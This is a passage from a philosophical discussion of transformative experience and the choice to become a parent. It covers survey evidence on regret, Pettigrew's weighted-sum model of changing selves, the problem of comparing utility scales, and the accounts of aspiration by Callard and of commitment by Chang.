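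A parent's statement "I'm so glad I had her" is weak evidence that having a child made the parent's life better. Harman suggests asking why the parent is glad. If the answer is mainly that this child would not otherwise exist, the listener should discount it. If the parent has weighed what she gained against what she lost, her judgment can be worth relying on. This is good advice for a conversation with a friend, but it is harder to follow with a survey. Asking parents in a survey whether they regret having children is close to asking whether they are glad they did, so a low rate of regret may mostly reflect love. Parents who admit to regret are more informative, because they say it despite their attachment. Childless people may also be attached to the person they have become, so a low rate of regret among them is just as hard to interpret.

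Surveys of well-being avoid some of this by asking people how they are doing now, not how their life compares with another. Harman warns against making too much of studies that find parents less happy than non-parents, since parenthood may reduce everyday happiness and still be deeply valuable because of its meaning. Paul can hardly object, as her own notion of subjective value covers more than pleasure and pain. A gap in happiness between the groups also need not be the effect of having a child, because people who have children may differ from people who don't in other ways that affect their happiness.

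An average also doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed. Suppose parenthood lowers well-being by 1 point on average. Every parent might lose 1 point, or 70% might gain 2 points while the other 30% lose 8 (these figures are invented). Someone who knows nothing else about herself should expect to lose a point in either case. But in the second case, a woman with good reason to think she resembles the majority should expect to gain.

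To know that, she has to decide whom to compare herself with. She belongs to many groups, such as women of her age, people with her income and people who were never keen on babies. If 70% of one group and 55% of another value being parents, the figures fall on opposite sides of the break-even point of 0.625. The philosopher Sarah Moss has used this difficulty about reference classes to defend a version of Paul's challenge. In her view, people should act on what they know, so if the woman cannot rule out that she belongs with the 55%, she doesn't know enough to act on the 70%. This is a demanding standard. Patients face the same difficulty when they use trial results to choose a treatment, and most people think patients can choose rationally by looking for those most like themselves.

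In *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, Mathony and Messerli (2022) asked whether people predict their happiness less accurately when the experience is transformative. They reviewed 84 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, most of which compared what one group of people predicted with what another group reported after the event. After excluding studies about particular emotions and others that didn't fit their categories, they had four studies of transformative experiences, with 926 participants, and 44 of other experiences, with 4,104.

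Mathony and Messerli measured the average error by Hedges's g, which expresses the gap between prediction and report in standard deviations. They ignored whether people had predicted too much or too little, so that errors in opposite directions would not cancel out. The error was 0.7057 for transformative experiences and 0.6969 for the rest. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.486), and the two errors were equivalent in a further test that treated any difference smaller than 0.24 as negligible. They conclude that the transformative nature of an experience is not what makes it hard to predict.

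Four studies are very few to support that conclusion. The test also appears to have treated individual participants, rather than studies, as the independent observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The example of a transformative event is a serious disease, which is very different from choosing to have a child. Comparing groups also cannot show whether individuals know how they will react. If half of a group will love parenthood and half will hate it, the group's average prediction could be perfect even if no one knew which half they were in. An error of 0.7 standard deviations gives little reason to trust anyone's forecasts, although the psychologists who ran the earlier meta-analysis attribute much of it to how researchers ask the questions. The finding gives some support to Dougherty and colleagues' suspicion that newness is not the main problem, but it is of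 little use to a couple deciding whether to have a child.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The discussion so far assumes that the chooser can list the ways parenthood might go and is unsure only which will happen or what each is worth. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, think this misses what is unusual about Paul's cases. A prospective parent may expect to discover possibilities she cannot yet describe, and they call such discovery awareness growth. She might learn of a kind of tiredness in which people still function reasonably well, which was not on her list. Or she might find that how much she enjoys company depends on how sociable her child is, a distinction she had never thought to draw.

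They represent this by adding one more entry to her list, a catch-all for whatever she has left out. To value it, she should ask how someone with her beliefs and preferences, but with greater awareness, would value it. If she isn't sure, she should take an average weighted by her credences. In the simplest case, where she expects her awareness to grow but her probabilities for the listed events and the catch-all to stay the same, the rule is:

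v(outcome) = Σ P(vᵢ⁺) × vᵢ⁺(outcome)

Here v is her present valuation, each vᵢ⁺ is a valuation she might have once she is more aware, and P(vᵢ⁺) is her credence that she will have it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that she gives the outcomes she can describe a total credence of 0.8, and that on average they are worth 8 to her if she has a child. The catch-all gets the remaining 0.2. She thinks her more aware self is equally likely to value it at 6 or at −20, so she values it now at −7. Having a child is then worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−7) = 5, compared with 4 for remaining childless. If the bad surprise were worth −30 instead of −20, the two options would tie.

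Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she can form credences about the value of something she cannot describe by looking at similar people who have already experienced it and at how surprises turned out in similar decisions. Someone who has changed careers, for example, may have found that the surprises were sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad. This is reasonable, but it relies on the messy evidence that Dougherty and colleagues described, and it is weakest for the rare, extreme surprises that matter most to Paul's swamping argument.

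Under their rule, she should also defer to a future self only if that self is more enlightened than she is now. This condition is easy to accept if she has only become aware of a new kind of tiredness. It is harder to apply if parenthood also changes what she cares about, because she must then judge whether the mother she would become sees things more clearly or just wants different things.

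## Choosing when the choice will change what you value

As Pettigrew's adoption case showed, someone can know exactly what parenthood would bring and still not know which values to base the decision on. Suppose a woman in that position now cares most about her friends and her work, and would rather stay childless. If she has a child, she will come to put her family first and prefer being a parent, but otherwise she will go on preferring to be childless.

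She could use the utilities she has now. As Villiger's survey explains, people in standard decision theory decide by their current preferences alone, and the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs concludes that transformative choices pose no special problem for it. On this view, the woman should stay childless. But in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Erik, who can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month to get a trip to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety, so it would be foolish to buy it because he would enjoy it today. A defender of current preferences can reply that Erik already cares about whether he will enjoy himself at ninety. That is fair, but the woman must then decide how much to care now about what she would want as a parent, which is the problem she started with.

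### The vampire next door

She could instead go by how she would feel afterwards. Paul's main example against this comes from *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her 2014 book. A person has one chance to become a vampire, permanently. She would have sharper senses and great strength, but would have to avoid sunlight and drink blood (from farm animals, in this version). All her friends have done it, and they love it. Paul adds a neighbour who used to be a vegetarian and a practising Buddhist. A vampire bit her against her will, and now she loves being a vampire too. *Arguing with the Vampire* (Bloom, 2019) quotes this passage from the book.

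The neighbour's approval doesn't show that the bite was good by the standards she had before it, because the bite gave her the standards by which she approves. Paul (2019), *Reply to Symposiasts*, compares this to a frontal lobotomy. Even if everyone who had one were content afterwards, that would be no reason to have one. When an experience makes people glad they had it, their gladness is not an independent test of whether they chose well. Harman's worry about parents who are glad they had their children is different. It concerns what their gladness is evidence of, whereas the vampire's report may be accurate and still not give a human being a reason to become a vampire.

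Bloom, a psychologist, gives the vampire some good replies. Someone who dislikes jazz could take a course that would teach her to love it, and it would be silly to refuse because she doesn't like jazz now. People's preferences change all the time, and other things being equal, more happiness is better than less. Bloom's narrator has a better reason to refuse the bite, because the vampires in this version feed on people. Anyone who thinks their moral views are correct has reason not to want to lose them.

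Parenthood seems to fall between the jazz course and the lobotomy. Parents remember their earlier lives and can still think critically about them, so their approval counts for more than a lobotomy patient's. Coming to prefer family to friends doesn't usually go against anyone's moral views either. But the woman may lose much of what she now cares about if she has a child, whereas a jazz course would take up only a few evenings.

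Later approval may also fail to favour either choice. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) discuss the idea that laws should aim to make people better off by their own judgment. They argue that this test can be indeterminate for transformative choices, since people might be happy whichever option they chose. The woman in the example would endorse either parenthood or childlessness once she was living that life. Paul and Sunstein allow that directly comparing her welfare in the two lives might settle which is better, though they see serious questions about whether such different goods can be compared.

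Paul thinks the woman may reasonably refuse to become a parent, even if she would be happier as one, because she wants to remain the person she is. Others would then be wrong to say that she fails to see what is good for her. She may just as reasonably choose to become someone new, for the sake of what Paul calls revelation. This view protects her from other people's pressure, but if she cares about both her present values and her later happiness, it gives her little help in choosing.

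### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew had spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child. The book proposes a way to take both present and future values into account. In a 2021 essay for the blog Open for Debate, also titled *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew suggests that a person is a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the whole group and later hands that power to the next self. Since its decisions affect later selves, it should give some weight to what they value.

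In Pettigrew's terms, a local utility is how much a person values an outcome at one time. The person should choose by a global utility, which is a weighted sum of the local ones:

U(outcome) = β₁ × u₁(outcome) + β₂ × u₂(outcome) + … + βₙ × uₙ(outcome)

Here u₁ to uₙ are the person's local utility functions at different times in the life that the outcome describes, and β₁ to βₙ are the weights she gives them. The weights are never negative, and in the book they add up to 1. If she is unsure how things will go, she calculates expected utility as usual, using these global utilities and her present credences.

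Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman's present self rates parenthood 4 and childlessness 8. As a parent, she would rate parenthood 14. As an older childless woman, she would still rate childlessness 8. If her present self has weight w, her later self has weight 1 − w, so the totals are:

Parenthood: 4w + 14(1 − w) = 14 − 10w

Childlessness: 8w + 8(1 − w) = 8

Parenthood has the higher score only if w is below 0.6. With equal weights it scores 9, so she should have the child, although she doesn't want one now. Pettigrew accepts this kind of result and compares it to voting against one's narrow interests out of concern for other people.

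If she isn't certain that her values would change, childlessness looks better. Suppose there is a 30% chance that as a parent she would still rate parenthood 4. The expected value of parenthood is then 0.7 × (14 − 10w) + 0.3 × 4, or 11 − 7w, which is higher than the 8 for childlessness only if w is below about 0.43. With equal weights, parenthood now has the lower value, 7.5.

The example also simplifies by treating her future as one self. If she counted every year of her life equally, one year of not wanting a child would count for very little against forty years of being glad to have one. Her past would make some difference, since she may have spent fifteen years building a life without children. Pettigrew thinks that past selves deserve weight when they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. An earlier self who gave up a great deal for her career might therefore deserve weight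 in her decision, even if she now cares less about that career.

### Weights for people unlike oneself

So the answer depends heavily on the weights, and rationality alone does little to determine them. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that the model's only strict requirement is that the weights add up to 1. The woman can choose w = 0.5 and have a child, or w = 0.7 and stay childless, without breaking any rule. Pettigrew agrees that the rule permits both, but argues that some weightings are more reasonable than others.

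One proposal is to give more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's present values. A left-wing voter who expects to become right-wing with age doesn't seem obliged to vote partly for the right today. In the book, Pettigrew supports the proposal with Derek Parfit's idea of psychological connectedness, which includes connections such as shared memories and values. People are usually more closely connected to their present selves than to their distant future selves. Giving closer selves more weight keeps people from abandoning their values whenever some other set would be easier to satisfy.

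But it also entrenches whatever someone happens to value now. Pettigrew raises this danger in the earlier paper and calls it chauvinism. The more parenthood would change the woman, the less her future self would count. If the change is large enough to raise w to 0.7, parenthood scores 7, which is lower than the alternative, however reasonable the parent's values are. Pettigrew says something has gone wrong if a person decides against adopting for this reason.

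Burri makes a similar point with two examples. Fernando wants to commit part of his pension to charity, but knows that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should act on his present values and make the commitment. Fernanda wants the portraits now and will prefer charity when she retires. Giving more weight to values similar to her present ones favours the portraits, but Burri reasonably thinks that her later values might deserve more weight because they are morally better. This doesn't help much with parenthood, because caring most about one's family is not obviously better or worse than caring most about one's friends and work.

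Asking which values they want to have helps some people settle the weights. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to care about it slightly less, and so has a reason to spend time with a more frivolous friend. Someone who doesn't want a child but wishes she did is in a similar position. But the question doesn't help the woman in the example, who is content to put her friends first and, as a parent, would be just as content to put her family first. Her preferences about her preferences would change along with the preferences themselves. She could look to a third level of preferences, but those could change too, and there is no reason to expect any higher level to stay fixed.

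### Putting two selves on one scale

The woman's numbers also have to be on the same scale at different times. Suppose someone halves all the utilities of her future self as a parent, so that parenthood gets 7 instead of 14. Her preferences as a parent keep the same order and proportions. But with equal weights, parenthood now scores 5.5 and loses to childlessness. It loses under any other weights too, because neither self rates it above 7. Even a cut from 14 to 12 would make the two options tie at equal weights.

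A standard way to measure utilities, which Pettigrew adopts, uses gambles. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, gives the example of someone who scores the best outcome 10 and the worst 0. If she would be equally happy with a third outcome for certain or a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, the third outcome gets 7.5. These scores show how far apart the outcomes are for one self, but because the 10 and the 0 were arbitrary, they don't show whether ten points for that self are worth as much as ten points for another.

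Paul raised this as one of two objections to the model in a 2022 review of Pettigrew's book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry summarises. Research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are hard to make. If someone rates her life an 8 both before and after losing her sight, she may be doing equally well, or she may now use the scale differently.

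Pettigrew's answer is to match intervals, using differences in value that are the same size for both selves to put their utilities on the same scale. Suppose the woman is confident that getting rid of a bad toothache matters as much to her now as it would if she were a parent. If it is worth 2 points on her present scale and 1 point on the parent's, she should double all the parent's numbers, so a 7 for parenthood becomes 14. She also needs a common zero. Subtracting 5 points from all the parent's doubled utilities would keep the differences between them the same, but if the two selves are weighted equally, it would lower parenthood's score from 9 to 6.5.

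This works only if the woman can find things that matter equally to both selves. Toothache is a plausible candidate, but she has to use it to measure love for a child and the loss of a career, which are much bigger and may have little in common with it. She doesn't need great precision, though. If both selves get equal weight, she should have the child if she can be confident that the parent's rating, on her present scale, would be above 12.

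Randell objects instead to the use of gambles to measure value. Some experiences are valuable partly because they are risky. A mountaineer would value a climb differently if it carried no danger, so the gambles she would accept for other outcomes don't correctly measure the climb's value. Randell thinks many transformative experiences are similar, because people learn about themselves by risking a change they may dislike. This is convincing for climbing Everest and perhaps for some careers, but less so for parenthood, because most parents would probably be happy to have the same child without the risk of regretting it.

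The philosopher R. A. Briggs offers an alternative based on prudence. According to the encyclopedia entry, Briggs gives priority to the preferences a person actually has over those she would have had otherwise, but doesn't favour present preferences over future ones. This sensibly stops someone from worrying about what she would have wanted in a life she never led. But this priority is hard to apply before a choice that determines which preferences will be actual. If the woman has a child, the parent's preferences will be actual, and if she doesn't, the older childless woman's will be, so each choice could turn out to be right by the preferences that follow from it. The proposal also requires comparing the strength of preferences at different times, so it doesn't avoid the problem of scales.

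### Is the parent the same person?

Paul also objects in the review that Pettigrew treats future selves as third parties. Combining the utilities of several selves is much like combining the preferences of several citizens, but a woman thinking about her own future is not normally thinking about a group of other people. Pettigrew would not find this embarrassing. The 2021 essay embraces the collective picture and finds earlier versions of it in Hume and, on some readings, in Buddhist thought.

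It is harder for Pettigrew to explain what the woman owes to a self who will exist only if she decides to have a child. Erik will reach ninety, if he lives, whichever pension offer he takes, but if the woman stays childless, there will never be a parent whose wishes she has ignored. She may still have reason to care how good her life as a parent would be, but this doesn't look much like a duty to somebody her decision affects.

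Rebecca Chan doubts that the parent's happiness counts as a benefit to the woman choosing. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears that it will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. According to the encyclopedia entry, Chan (2019) holds that someone like him remains the same person metaphysically but may lose his practical identity, which includes his core preferences and goals. She takes self-interest to be concern for the self with that practical identity. If parenthood would change the woman this deeply, the 14 in the example benefits somebody she doesn't identify with, and a purely self-interested chooser could ignore it.

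If she could ignore the parent's happiness, she could ignore the parent's misery too. But most people who expect to be miserable as parents think they have a selfish reason not to have children. Bloom's vampire makes a similar point when she tells the narrator that he wouldn't worry so much about what being a vampire is like if he thought it would happen to someone else. Most new parents also change less than Parfit's Russian fears he will. The encyclopedia entry cites studies in which people treated moral character and personality as most central to who someone is. Pettigrew's friends who had children came to value time with their children more, but they liked their friends no less than before. So Chan's point may apply to some parents, but probably not to the typical one.

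### Ways of coming to value something new

In Pettigrew's example, a woman compares two finished sets of values, as though she had to choose one on a particular day. Other philosophers focus more on how a person moves from one set to the other.

Ullmann-Margalit held that big decisions fall outside ordinary rational choice because they change the person who makes them and cannot be undone. She advised taking smaller, reversible steps where possible. A couple can live together before they marry, and someone thinking of emigrating can spend a year abroad. Parenthood allows less of this, a problem that also affected Villiger and de Vries's proposal to split up decisions. The woman could look after a friend's children or become a short-term foster carer, but if she then had her own child and it went badly, she could not undo the birth. If she waits, she can change her mind only for a time, because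 she may become too old to have a child.

Small steps can also change a person's values. The encyclopedia entry describes how love can grow from a smile, to a coffee, to a dinner, and then to a life that neither person could have imagined, although no single step was transformative. If a year of fostering made the woman want a child, she would have learned something about herself, but she might also have begun to judge the question by different values. This gradual change is less worrying than the vampire's bite because she could stop and reflect at each stage, but she would still have no neutral position from which to compare her old values with her new ones.

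Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) treats such a process as a rational way to acquire values. An aspirant partly grasps something's value and acts to grasp it better. Someone who takes a class to learn to love classical music can't yet hear most of what is good in it, but she suspects there is more to hear and knows her present reasons are incomplete. A woman might aspire to be a parent in the same way. She sees something worthwhile in her sister's life with a baby, spends more time with them, and tries to understand what she is missing. Callard's account explains what is wrong with the vampire neighbour's case, since the neighbour was not trying to appreciate anything when the vampire bit her.

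Aspiration can continue after the birth, because people go on learning how to be parents for years. But unlike a music student, who can drop the class if she never comes to love Mozart, a parent who never comes to value parenthood still has a child to bring up. Callard's account also fits people who already feel some pull towards parenthood much better than it fits the woman in the example, who may feel none. She could equally aspire to a deeper appreciation of friendship, solitude or work, and she can't use the account to decide which of these to pursue.

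Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming event, such as an operation that restores someone's sight, from choices that themselves transform the person who makes them. A Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up a life of luxury to work in a war zone may change who she is by making that decision, before she has treated any patients there. Chang thinks this happens through commitment. By committing herself to an option, a person can give herself a new reason to pursue it.

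Chang limits the power to create reasons by commitment, because otherwise people could justify anything by choosing it. A gangster can't acquire a good reason to shoot his enemy in the knees just by deciding to. On Chang's wider view, a commitment can settle a choice only when a person's other reasons have failed to settle it. This suits someone who has thought hard about having a child and finds neither life better than the other. She can commit herself to becoming a parent without waiting for parenthood to change her values, even though the step is irreversible. But she could equally well commit herself to staying childless, and Chang's account gives no grounds for choosing one commitment over the other. Nor does it clearly help the woman who now rates childlessness 8 and parenthood 4. Her present reasons already favour childlessness, so before she could commit herself to having a child,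 she would have to decide whether the parent's 14 gives her a reason now.
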